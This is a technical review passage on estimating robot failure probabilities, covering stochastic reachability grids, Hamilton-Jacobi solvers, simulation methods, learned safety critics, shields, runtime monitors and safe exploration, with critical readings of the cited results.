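Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, give the recursion for continuous states. Let W_k(s) be the probability that a robot in state s at step k reaches the failure set by step N. Inside the failure set W is always 1, and outside it W_N is 0. For earlier steps, outside the failure set,

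W_k(s) = ∫ W_{k+1}(s′) T(ds′ | s, μ_k(s))

Here μ_k(s) is the action that the policy takes in state s at step k, and T is the probability of landing in a small region around s′. This is the recursion for the Hazard Indicator with an integral in place of the sum over cells. W₀ is the failure probability under the deployed policy. Choosing the action that minimizes the integral at every step gives the failure probability under the best policy.

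One example is a heating system that must keep two rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours, divided into 60 steps, while it is 6 °C outside. It can heat only one room at a time. A command to switch works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1 and selects the wrong setting with probability 0.1. The recursion gives the safest command for each pair of temperatures, and shows from which temperatures the system can stay in range with a probability of, say, 0.95. The calculation is easy with two continuous variables.

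The integral rarely has an exact solution, so a program replaces it with a sum over cells. Abate, Katoen and colleagues, in *A two-step scheme for approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, choose one point in each cell and compute the probability of moving from that point into each of the other cells. They merge everything outside the safe region into a single failure state. The error then satisfies

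|p − p_δ| ≤ N K δ

where p is the true probability of staying safe for N steps, p_δ is the grid's value, δ is the diameter of the largest cell, and K limits how steeply the probability can change from one place to the next. Each step adds an error of at most Kδ, because the program treats a robot anywhere in a cell as if it were at the chosen point. Halving the cells halves the bound, and doubling the horizon doubles it.

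The constant K can be very large. For a system with a single mode of operation, K is the volume of the safe region times the fastest rate at which the transition density changes with the starting point. Suppose a robot in a 10 m corridor drifts at random with a standard deviation of 10 cm per step and fails if it reaches either end. K is then 242 per metre, and keeping the error to at most 0.01 over 30 steps requires cells of 1.4 micrometres, or about seven million cells for one dimension. On a 10 m by 10 m floor, K is 40 times larger and the cells must be 35 nanometres across.

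The cells don't need to be that small, and Abate, Katoen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative. For the corridor, a more careful estimate of the steepness gives a K of 4 per metre, which allows cells of 0.08 mm. Less noise makes the bound worse. If the drift falls to 1 cm per step, the original K rises a hundredfold. The bound doesn't apply to a robot with no randomness.

An engineer can allow for the error by requiring a higher probability of safety on the grid than the real system needs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives this correction for controllers computed on a grid, again with a term proportional to the horizon and the cell size. The correction fails when the term is too large. If the error could be 0.02 and the robot must be safe with probability 0.99, the required probability on the grid would be 1.01, which is impossible.

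### Adaptive cells and recent tools

Hazard changes quickly near a staircase and slowly in the middle of a room, so equal-sized cells waste memory. *FAUST²* (Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) can estimate how steeply the hazard changes in each region and use small cells only where the local error is high. *StocHy* (2019) starts with a coarse grid and repeatedly splits the cells with the largest error until the total error is acceptable. Adaptive grids can save a great deal of memory when the danger is confined to a small region, but the number of cells still generally grows exponentially with the number of variables.

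StocHy can also use an *interval Markov decision process*, in which each transition has a lowest and a highest probability that hold for every point in the cell. Solving for the least and most favourable values gives a lower and an upper bound on the true probability of staying safe. These bounds are reliable but can be useless. *Stochastic reachability of a target tube* reports a 2018 comparison in which the task was to stay inside a box for ten steps. StocHy's lower bounds were trivial from three dimensions upwards, even with smaller cells.

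More recent work has tightened the bounds. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) compares several kinds of abstraction, and in its case studies the success rates in simulation were closer to the upper bounds than the lower ones. A designer who relies on the guaranteed lower bound will therefore tend to overestimate the danger. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), a comparison of tools on shared problems, measures accuracy by the average gap between the bounds over all cells. That average can hide a region where the gap is large. For example, the mean gap could be 0.05 because a tenth of the cells have a gap of 0.5 and the rest have none.

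The newest results come from *DARSY* (2026), a tool that estimates the transition probabilities from samples of a system whose equations are unknown. One of its benchmarks is a temperature control task with a single temperature, 1,002 states and two actions.

| Samples | Time to build the model | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 s | 0 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 s | 0.251 |
| 100,000 | 107.9 s | 0.738 |

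These are the figures for the tighter of its two methods. The ordinary interval method still gave a guaranteed probability of zero with 100,000 samples. The controller built from 1,000 samples succeeded in 99.6 per cent of simulated runs, so the guarantee was zero because there was too little data, not because the controller was bad. On another benchmark, ten times as many samples raised the time from 171 to 4,988 seconds, probably because the computer ran out of its 24 GB of memory. Tools that are given the equations have an easier task, but a computation that takes two minutes for one dimension is still far from practical for a robot arm, which has many more.

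A controller can also compensate for part of the error that coarse cells introduce. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) calculates how far apart two trajectories from the same cell can drift during one step, and makes the controller robust to a deviation of that size. Its example is a quadcopter. The method estimates the transition probabilities by simulating every action from every cell, so the amount of computation still rises with the number of cells.

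### The equation for the safety value

The safety value is the smallest margin on the path when the robot acts as well as it can. It is the solution of a partial differential equation that relates each point only to its immediate surroundings, so computing it doesn't require a table of transition probabilities.

Let V(x, τ) be the safety value over a horizon of τ seconds, and let f(x, u, d) be the rate at which the state changes when the robot applies control u and the disturbance is d. In a short time Δτ the robot moves to x + f Δτ, where the value is approximately V + (∇V · f) Δτ. The robot picks u to make this as large as possible and the disturbance makes it as small as possible. A longer horizon can only lower the smallest margin, so an increase counts as zero. This gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*,

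∂V/∂τ = min{0, max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)}

with V(x, 0) = g(x), the margin in the present state.

For the braking robot, with gap d, speed v and maximum braking a, the solution at horizon τ is d − vτ + aτ²/2 until the robot stops, and d − v²/(2a) after that. At 2 m/s with braking of 2 m/s², a horizon of half a second gives d − 0.75 m, and any horizon of at least one second gives d − 1 m. The value stops changing because the stopped robot no longer closes the gap, whereas a hazard under continuing noise usually keeps rising with the horizon.

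Most robots have no such formula, and the *level-set method* solves the equation numerically. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, use a standard version:

1. Store the margin g at every grid point.
2. Estimate the slope of V along each axis from nearby points. Their scheme uses six cells per axis and gives less weight to those on the far side of a kink.
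3. Find the best control and the worst disturbance for that slope, and add a little artificial smoothing to keep the calculation stable at kinks.
4. Advance V by a short time step, during which no influence may travel further than three quarters of a cell.
5. Wherever the new value is higher than the old one, keep the old one.
6. Repeat until the horizon is complete. The points with V at or below zero are those from which the robot can't be sure of avoiding failure.

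The limit in step 4 means that finer cells also need more time steps. Halving the spacing in three dimensions creates eight times as many cells and doubles the number of time steps, which takes about 16 times as much computation.

### A solver fast enough for the control loop

Engineers have usually run this calculation in advance, which takes minutes to hours, and stored the result for the robot to look up. The stored values become unreliable when the floor gets wetter or the wind picks up. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that can repeat the whole calculation while the robot is moving. The table shows how many times a second it can do this. The three- and four-dimensional problems are both pursuits. In the three-dimensional one, a vehicle tries to get within 5 m of another that moves at the same speed.

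| Problem | Points per axis | Cells | Workstation | Embedded computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D pursuit | 41 | 69,000 | 202 | 66 |
| 3D pursuit | 51 | 133,000 | 112 | 35 |
| 3D pursuit | 101 | 1.03 million | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 4D pursuit | 31 | 0.92 million | 61 | 19 |
| 4D pursuit | 51 | 6.8 million | 4.5 | not reported |

The embedded computer is an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, which a robot could carry. At these computing speeds, a robot can update its safety values for a changed floor or wind within a fraction of a second if three or four variables describe the robot. But the four-dimensional grid is coarse, since 31 points spread over 20 m are 67 cm apart.

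In three dimensions, with 51 points per axis, the solver's dangerous region differs from that of an established program by four cells out of about 11,200. In four dimensions, with each program at its default settings, Weekly and Bayen's dangerous region was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller. They traced the difference to the amount of artificial smoothing and the treatment of the grid's outer edge. When both settings were aligned, the regions agreed to within 0.6 per cent. One program would classify a robot between the two boundaries as safe and the other would classify it as in danger, so a designer should treat small positive values as dangerous too.

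The curse of dimensionality remains, and Weekly and Bayen write that they "only move the constants". At 31 points per axis and the time per cell from their timings, six dimensions would take about 16 seconds, which is acceptable for a calculation done in advance, but twelve would take 440 years and three exabytes of memory. Above four dimensions, they recommend splitting the system into parts or learning the values with a neural network.

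They have not yet tested the solver as a safety filter. Their closed-loop demonstration is a simulation in which six drones fight wildfires in shifting wind, and the solver computes which drone can reach each place soonest. They have also yet to test whether frequent updates prevent more failures than stored values when the wind or the floor changes during a mission.

### Splitting a system into parts

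At 100 points per axis, a grid over all twelve variables needs 8 × 10²⁴ bytes, while splitting them into three groups of four reduces this to 2.4 GB. The wildfire simulation benefits from a similar split. Its six drones have twelve horizontal coordinates in total, but they don't affect each other's flight and all obey the same equation, so one two-dimensional calculation is enough for all six.

Splitting a calculation is risky when the parts share a limited resource. Suppose a drone flies diagonally into a corner at 2 m/s towards each wall and can brake at 2 m/s² in total, in any direction. Calculated separately, the stopping distance for each wall is 1 m, so a drone 1.2 m from both walls seems to have 20 cm to spare. But the drone has to divide its braking between the two directions, which leaves 1.41 m/s² for each. It then needs 1.41 m to stop in each direction, so a collision is unavoidable.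 The separate calculations produce a false-safe error because each one uses the full braking force.

Splitting the calculation by coordinate can also produce false alarms. A robot hits a box only if both its coordinates are within the box's limits at the same moment. Separate calculations can show that each coordinate must enter those limits at some time, but not that both must do so together, so they may flag a robot that would pass the box safely.

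*Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar, 2015) stores transition probabilities in smaller tables by using the fact that each variable often depends on only a few others. In a row of twelve rooms, for example, each room's next temperature might depend only on its current temperature and those of its neighbours. With ten cells per temperature, a full transition table has 10²⁴ entries, while separate tables for the rooms have 102,000 in total. The description of the system is smaller, but the chance that some room gets too cold still depends on all twelve temperatures, which have 10¹² combinations.

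### Moving sets instead of filling cells

For a single flight, an engineer can compute *reach sets* instead of a value for every possible state. A reach set contains only the states the robot could be in after a given step, based on where it might start and what disturbances it might meet. *PRREACH* (Fronda, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) applies reach sets to a drone with all twelve variables and stores each one as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of direction vectors. With 24 directions, a zonotope in twelve dimensions takes 300 numbers, or 2.4 kB. If the equations of motion are linear, moving the set forward one step only requires multiplying the centre and the directions by a matrix and adding directions for the wind, though a real drone's equations are only approximately linear.

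Fronda and colleagues combine the reach sets with maps of population and building density in Philadelphia. They average the hazard over the set at each step, p_k, and calculate the total risk as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T). A program then searches for the smallest change to the drone's controller that keeps this risk below a limit. In simulations with a weak rotor, a faulty position sensor or wind, new controllers computed before the flight reduced the risk by up to 24 per cent, and those computed during the flight reduced it by up to 53 per cent. In one example the risk fell from 0.79 to 0.61, but the drone finished further from its target.

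Averaging hazard over a set of states treats every state as equally likely. Suppose the set is a 10 m strip with a crowd in one metre of it, where a collision is certain. The average hazard is 0.1, even if the wind carries the drone into that metre six times out of ten. If the engineer knows less about the wind and has to extend the strip to 20 m, the average falls to 0.05, so greater uncertainty about the drone's position can make it look safer.

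The product over steps depends on the step length, just as the product over map cells that Laconte and colleagues criticised depends on the cell size. The experiments use 25 steps of 0.01 s. Halving the step length with the same average hazards would raise a risk of 0.79 to 0.96. A drone is also very unlikely to have a 79 per cent chance of hitting someone in a quarter of a second. The number can therefore rank controllers at a fixed step length, but it is not a failure probability.

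### Grids of situations

Engineers can also keep the table small by describing the robot's circumstances instead of its coordinates. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) does this for a warehouse vehicle with four yes-or-no questions: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether there is an obstacle, a person or another vehicle. The answers give 16 situations. Tests supply the probabilities of moving between the situations and of failing in each, and a program then calculates the chance of failure in fewer than ten steps, which is a Hazard Indicator.

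| Situation, away from doors | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 0.44 |
| A person | 0.37 |
| A person and another vehicle | 0.22 |
| Nothing nearby | 0.20 |
| An obstacle, a person and another vehicle | 0.11 |

The most crowded of these situations has the lowest score of any situation tested. The vehicle may slow down in a crowd, or the tests may have contained too few such cases, but Proma and colleagues don't explain the result. They also don't state how long a step lasts, so the scores can't be converted into a risk per hour.

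The calculation covers only 12 situations because the case study assumes that the tests never produced a door and an obstacle together. Proma and colleagues warn that leaving out unobserved situations can hide rare dangers. Omitting them can also make the remaining scores too low, since the model has no route to failure through them.

"A person is present" covers both somebody standing 10 m away and somebody stepping out half a metre ahead. The score is an average over such cases, so it may help a manager decide where to allow vehicles, but it can't be used to decide when a vehicle should brake. Questions about distance and speed would help, but each yes-or-no question doubles the size of the table, and twenty of them produce more than a million situations.

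### Simulation and rare failures

Simulation avoids the grid altogether. An engineer starts the simulated robot in the state of interest, lets it run for the length of the horizon, repeats this many times and counts the failures. To estimate a failure probability p with a relative standard error r takes about

n = (1 − p)/(p r²)

runs. For p = 1 in 10,000 and r = 10 per cent, n is about a million, of which about 100 will be failures. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula. A run takes longer to compute for a complicated robot, but a humanoid needs no more runs than a cart with the same failure probability.

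The number of runs needed depends on how rare the failures are. A robot that fails once in a thousand hours fails in about one three-second period out of 1.2 million, and estimating that probability to the same accuracy takes 120 million runs. Showing only that a probability is below some limit takes fewer runs. For example, 30,000 runs without a failure indicate, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is below 1 in 10,000.

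Each simulation estimate applies to one starting state and one policy. Running a million simulations for each cell of a three-dimensional grid with a million cells would take 10¹² runs, while the grid recursion calculates all the cells together. Simulation is therefore good for checking a finished robot in selected states, but it is a poor way to produce an indicator that the robot can consult in any state.

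*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making failures common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Suppose a robot's stopping point is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the wall is 37.2 cm beyond the average. The robot hits the wall once in 10,000 stops. An engineer can move the average stopping point to the wall, so that half the simulated runs end in a collision. The engineer then weights each collision by its probability density under the real distribution divided by its density under the altered one. A run that just reaches the wall counts as about 0.001 of a collision, and one that goes further counts as less. The weighted collision rate is still 1 in 10,000, but about 420 runs now give 10 per cent accuracy.

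The engineer has to know how the robot can fail. If the robot can also hit the wall because of a steering fault, but the altered simulation makes only late braking more common, the runs may contain no steering faults. The estimate will then look precise but be too low.

*Splitting* leaves the simulated physics unchanged. The engineer defines stages on the way to failure, such as smaller and smaller distances to the wall. At each stage, the engineer copies the runs that reach it, continues the copies with fresh random disturbances, and drops the other runs. If each of four stages has a probability of 1/10 given the one before, the overall probability is 1 in 10,000. In the ideal case, 3,600 runs per stage, or 14,400 in all, give 10 per cent accuracy. Splitting helps only if random events during the run affect its outcome, because copies of a run whose outcome was settled at the start all end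 the same way.

The stages work best when they follow the hazard, which is the quantity the engineer is trying to find. A rough estimate of the hazard, such as one from a coarse grid, is enough to define them. If the estimate is poor, the simulation needs more runs, but the result is still correct with enough runs.

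## Simulation experiments with learned failure probabilities

A robot can't run a million simulations before each move, but a neural network can learn in advance from simulations or recorded runs and then estimate the hazard of a new state in milliseconds. The network replaces the grid world's table and has no cells, so it can avoid the curse of dimensionality, but its estimates lack the error bound that a grid provides.

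### From the grid recursion to a safety critic

A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from a state and an action. Its training rule follows from the grid recursion. To score one action a, average the hazard over the states that may follow that action:

C(s, a, l) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) H(s′, l − 1)

Computing the sum requires the transition probabilities P, which are unknown for most real robots. But every recorded move from s to s′ is a random draw from those probabilities. If each draw shifts the critic's score slightly towards its result, the score settles near the average result, which is the sum.

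The horizon l is a further complication, because the network would need the number of remaining steps as an extra input. A common solution is to drop the step count and multiply by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. The training target for a recorded move is then

y = 1 if s′ is a failure, and y = γ C(s′, a′) otherwise

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between C(s, a) and y.

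With these targets, a failure after exactly N steps contributes γ to the power N − 1, and a run without failure contributes zero. This is equivalent to stopping the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, which gives a random horizon that averages 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. In the two-cell corridor of the EigenSafe example, where a fifty-step hazard doesn't distinguish the cells, a critic with γ = 0.9 would assign them values of 0.79 and 0.65.

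A discounted score is harder to interpret than a Hazard Indicator. With γ = 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away scores 0.37, the same as a 37 per cent chance of failing immediately with no danger afterwards. The horizon also depends on how often the robot makes decisions. With the same γ, the average horizon is 10 s at ten decisions a second but only 2 s at fifty, where the designer has to raise γ to 0.998 to restore the 10 s horizon.

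### Why few failures make a poor critic

If 100,000 recorded moves include ten failures, a network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only 0.0001 against the immediate outcomes. A critic can therefore have a low average error without having learned anything about danger.

Suppose an action leads to failure one time in twenty and the data contain twenty examples of it. There is a 36 per cent chance that none of the examples ended in failure, in which case the critic learns that the action is safe. If the robot can choose among ten such actions, at least one will have no recorded failures 99 times in 100. A safety filter that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk will therefore systematically select actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Jang and colleagues' robot arm passed over its top-scoring actions for a similar reason.

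Errors also spread backwards. A recorded failure directly raises the score of only the last move before it, and the scores of earlier moves rise through the scores of later ones. If the critic underestimates the risk of the last move, it will also underestimate the risk of the moves leading up to it. Collecting more data with an improved robot may not help, because a robot that has learned to avoid dangerous states seldom visits them.

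### Learned Risk Metric Maps

A simulator can supply plenty of failures, especially if the simulated robot moves at random. *Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems* (Allen, Xiao and Rus, 2023) uses this to estimate the probability that a vehicle with random controls will hit something. Its indicator is the continuous one most similar to the Hazard Indicator. From each training state, the program simulates 32 random movements of two seconds. From the end of each movement that avoided a collision, it simulates another 32. It then averages the outcomes, branch by branch, to get a collision probability over four seconds. This is the grid recursion with a two-step horizon and random samples instead of the transition table.

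A network with a single layer of 64 neurons learns to predict the result from the vehicle's sensor readings. For a simulated car, the input is 17 numbers, including heading, speed and the readings of 12 beams that detect obstacles. The network needs no map, but it gives the same score to different surroundings that produce the same readings.

Allen and colleagues tested the indicator with a "reckless driver", a program that steers the car to its goal without regard for obstacles, and a guardian that can take over. The car has four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. When the learned risk exceeds 0.85, the guardian brakes and turns as hard as it can until the risk drops. The simulation keeps running while the guardian computes, so a slow guardian reacts late.

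One rival guardian used a control barrier function, a hand-designed formula that restricts the car's controls as it approaches an obstacle. Another used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Both had complete information about the obstacles. The experiments tested each guardian on 2,048 random layouts.

| Guardian | Obstacles | Time per decision | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
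| Learned risk map | 5 | 2.4 ms | 45.3% | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| Barrier function | 5 | 52.9 ms | 46.2% | 35.1% | 18.8% |
| None | 5 | 1.0 ms | 44.4% | 55.4% | 0.1% |
| Full braking throughout | 5 | 0.3 ms | 0.6% | 9.0% | 90.4% |
| HJ reachability | 1 | 344 ms | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |

Some collisions are unavoidable because the car starts too close to an obstacle at too high a speed. If the collision rate under full braking, 9 per cent, is a rough minimum, the learned guardian prevented about 55 per cent of the avoidable collisions and the barrier function about 44 per cent. With 2,048 layouts, the sampling error of each collision rate is about one percentage point, so the difference is probably real. But the learned guardian hardly helped the car reach its goal. Collisions fell by 25.7 percentage points, but timeouts rose by 24.9, mostly because the guardian stopped the car and left it there.

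The reachability result can't be compared with the others because the software could handle only one obstacle, and there is no collision rate for an unguarded car with one obstacle. Allen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but in their abstract they still claim fewer collisions than with reachability. The 344 ms also reflects the software of the time. Weekly and Bayen's 2026 solver recomputes an entire four-dimensional grid in about 16 ms on a workstation, so slow computation is no longer a good argument against reachability for a car with four state variables.

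The argument remains good for a drone with twelve state variables. Allen and colleagues trained the same kind of network for a drone in rooms full of obstacles, using 65,536 sampled states. On new states its mean absolute error was 0.011, compared with 0.037 for the car. These errors are differences between probabilities, although Allen and colleagues describe them as less than 10 per cent of the true risk. If the true risk is 0.01, an error of 0.011 is larger than the risk. The "true" values also come from the same random sampling that produced the training data. The drone experiment measured only these errors and did not test a guardian to prevent crashes.

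### Learning the simulator as well

Allen and colleagues sampled from a simulator. If the equations of motion are unknown, a robot can instead learn a model of its surroundings from experience and run simulations inside it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) do this in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* with DreamerV3, a learning program that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how that state will change.

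Before each move, the shield uses the model to simulate many futures from the current latent state and counts those that contain a safety violation. If too many do, it replaces the proposed action with one from a separate policy trained for safety. The share of simulated futures with a violation is a Hazard Indicator for the robot's current policy.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many simulated futures the shield needs. To estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to simulate

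m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

futures. For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, that is 738 futures, and for an error of 0.01 it is about 74,000. The number of state variables doesn't matter, as in ordinary simulation.

The bound holds only if the learned model is accurate. In every state, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, must be at most ε²/(2n²) between the true and predicted distributions of the next state. This limits the model's contribution to the error to ε/2 and leaves the other ε/2 for error from the simulated futures.

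The condition is strict. Suppose a robot's position after a step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the model predicts the standard deviation correctly but the average slightly wrong. For ε = 0.1 and a horizon of 20 steps, the predicted average can be off by at most 0.05 mm. The condition must also hold in rarely visited states, including dangerous ones for which the model has little data. Goodall and Belardinelli cite earlier results on when the condition holds in particular settings, but don't show that it holds for DreamerV3 in their experiments.

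They tested the shield in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to goals and tries to avoid hazards. The robot saw only 64 by 64 pixel images. At first, the reward-seeking policy steered through a hazard because that was the shortest route, the shield made the robot brake, and the policy then steered the same way again. Goodall and Belardinelli addressed this by also penalising the policy for danger during training, in three ways. One of them uses a critic similar to the one described above.

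The table gives the range over these three versions. The comparison method is DreamerV3 without a shield but with an adjustable penalty for violations.

| Task | Training frames | Violations, shielded | Violations, comparison | Reward, shielded | Reward, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354–13,937 | 24,996 | 17.3–18.2 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720–30,839 | 52,157 | 9.2–10.6 | 15.8 |
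| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423–14,500 | 28,639 | 5.9–8.9 | 11.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 million | 17,049–19,039 | 46,153 | 16.6–19.5 | 19.7 |

The shield reduced violations by 41 to 63 per cent. It reduced reward slightly on PointGoal1 but by about a third or more on PointGoal2. Most violations seem to happen early. If the long PointGoal1 runs began like the short ones, the version with 13,937 violations in the first million frames had only about 3,100 in the next nine million. The model has to learn what a violation looks like from thousands that occur during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

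### Warnings from a finished controller

The operator of a trained controller may only want a warning that the current run is going wrong. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for this purpose that turns a continuous state space back into a table.

The monitor uses Q-values, the controller's estimates of the future reward from each available action. It divides each Q-value by a fixed width, rounds the result up, and groups states with identical rounded values. In the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole, this reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups. A random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined, then uses the groups visited so far in a run to estimate the probability that the run will end in a violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval reaches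 one half.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs of each. In the mountain-car task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill without crossing the left border. In the highway task, a car drives among others on three lanes.

| Task | Unsafe runs in training data | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
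| Cart-pole | 215 of 2,200 | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain-car | 279 of 2,200 | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Highway | 222 of 4,000 | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

The monitor performed much worse on the highway, the most realistic of the three tasks. It missed about a third of the collisions, and in some runs it raised the alarm with only one step left. The reported precision of about 96 per cent is a weighted average dominated by the 941 safe runs.

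The highway data contained about as many unsafe runs as the cart-pole data, so a shortage of failures can't be the whole explanation. The highway task has 15 state variables, but the monitor sorted its states into only 136 groups. When Zolfagharian and colleagues also counted how often a run visited each group, the overall accuracy score improved late in the run, but false alarms rose to 67.

A more basic weakness of grouping by expected reward is that it can put safe and dangerous states in the same group. Suppose one state leads to a reward of 5 for certain, and another leads with equal probability to a reward of 10 or to a crash with a reward of 0. Both have an expected reward of 5, and if their expected rewards match for every action, the monitor groups them together. It can separate dangerous states from safe ones only if the controller's reward already reflects the danger strongly enough.

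### Counting the ways out

Another way to avoid relying on rare failures is to measure something that changes long before a crash. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) proposes a safety threat indicator (STI) for self-driving cars, which measures how many escape routes other road users take away. The method divides the nearby road into cells and uses a route planner to find the cells the car can reach safely within a few seconds. If the car could reach 200 cells on an empty road but only 50 in traffic, the STI of the scene is 150/200, or 0.75.

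To score a single vehicle, the program removes it from the scene and counts again. If removing a lorry raises the count from 50 to 150, the lorry scores 0.5. Two vehicles that block the same gap can both score zero, because removing either one leaves the gap closed. Jha and colleagues note that a scene can have a high STI even though each vehicle in it has a low one.

The planner takes 2.37 s to check one cell for one vehicle at one moment in recorded traffic, which is far too slow to use in a moving car. Jha and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the planner's results from overhead images of the road. The network takes 5.7 ms, which is 414 times faster.

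Jha and colleagues report over 90 per cent accuracy on training data. In tests on simulated traffic, 96 per cent of the cells that the network marked as reachable were reachable, and it found 97 per cent of all reachable cells. On recordings from real roads, the figures fell to 83 and 87 per cent. They attribute the drop to inaccurate maps. Wrongly marked cells and missed cells nearly cancel out, so the total number of cells marked as reachable is only about 5 per cent too high on real roads. The total can look right even when the network has marked the wrong cells, and in a scene with almost no escape routes, a few such cells could hide the danger.

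High STI values were also rare in the real recordings. Half of the scenes had an STI of zero, and under 5 per cent had an STI of 0.9 or more. To get more dangerous examples, Jha and colleagues simulated 1,000 versions of a cut-in, in which another car overtakes and pulls in sharply. An accident within the next three seconds was more likely when the STI was higher.

They then trained a second controller that could override the car's usual one and was rewarded partly for keeping the STI low. Accidents fell from 565 to 128 in the 1,000 runs. All the runs were variations of one kind of event, and the controller was trained on a typical version of it. The main results don't include an override controller trained without the STI, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the indicator rather than from having a second controller that could brake.

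Counting lost options has a precedent in AI safety research on grid worlds. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a penalty to stop a learning program from doing needless damage, such as pushing a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The penalty is the average, over all states, of how much harder an action makes it to reach each state, compared with doing nothing. It worked in small grid worlds, but like a full transition table, it needs a value for every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation isn't tractable beyond grid worlds and suggest using a few representative states. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested a related penalty in SafeLife, a much larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life. They penalised changes in the program's ability to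 pursue a single randomly generated goal, and found that this was enough to avoid many side effects. SafeLife is still made of cells, so their experiment tests scaling to more states but not to continuous motion.

### Exploring without examples of failure

All the learned critics, models and monitors described above need examples of failure, which a robot can't safely collect on unfamiliar ground. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the robot can measure the danger at its current position on a continuous scale, for example by the steepness of a crater wall. A position counts as a failure if its danger exceeds a known limit. The robot starts in a safe area and knows how random its movements are, but doesn't know where the hazards are.

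The robot uses its measurements to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the danger at unvisited places and the uncertainty of each estimate. It treats a place as safe if the estimate plus β standard deviations is below the limit. A larger β makes the robot more cautious. The method works only if neighbouring places have similar danger, so it suits a crater with gently rising edges but not a landmine that gives no reading until the robot touches it.

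On a board of cells, the robot enters new territory only if three conditions hold:

1. The new cell is safe according to the Gaussian process.
2. From there, the robot can get back to the known safe area, whatever random deviations occur on the way.
3. Every cell where it might land by accident also meets the first two conditions.

To check whether the robot can return to the safe area, the program looks for a set of cells where each cell has an action that always keeps the robot inside the set and offers a chance of progress towards the safe area. Because the set is finite, the robot will eventually reach the safe area if it keeps taking these actions.

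Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials on eight maps. The robot's motion was so noisy that it made its intended move only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise slid diagonally, but it reached the goal in every trial without a violation. GoOSE, an earlier method that does not account for motion noise, failed in 65 per cent of trials, even though Shinde and colleagues had modified it to recheck each move.

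Because the possible landing points in continuous space can't all be listed, the program models the landing point with a normal distribution. It approximates the danger there with a second normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation it can calculate directly. It accepts the move if the mean danger plus β standard deviations is below the limit.

This check can miss a small hazard. Suppose the limit is 4, and the robot has a 99 per cent chance of landing where the danger is 0 and a 1 per cent chance of landing where it is 10. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. With β = 2, the result is 2.1, so the move passes. The grid version would reject it because one possible landing cell is unsafe.

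The continuous version also drops the requirement that the robot have a way back. Shinde and colleagues say this removes the guarantee that the robot can finish its task but still keeps it safe at each moment. Dropping the requirement is reasonable for their simulated rover, whose state is only its position and which can stop after every step. For a robot with momentum, it can also compromise safety. The braking robot half a metre from a wall at 2 m/s is safe at that moment, but it can't return to safety and will crash. Checking only whether each state is safe now would produce a false-safe error.

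| Continuous test, 425 runs per method | Reached goal | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| GoOSE, with falling β | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, with falling β | 88.5% | 9.9% |

Violations rose from none on the board to 6.8 per cent in continuous space, but the noise and the step size also changed, so the rise can't be attributed to continuous space alone. With only 80 trials on the board, a true violation rate of up to about 4 per cent could also have produced none. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations in continuous space mainly to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process.

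In the versions with a falling β, the robot becomes less cautious whenever it gets stuck, because β is lowered, to a minimum of 1.45. Even if the normal approximation were exact, that minimum would allow moves with a 7 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. Reducing β raised the success rate by 18 percentage points and the violation rate by 3 points.

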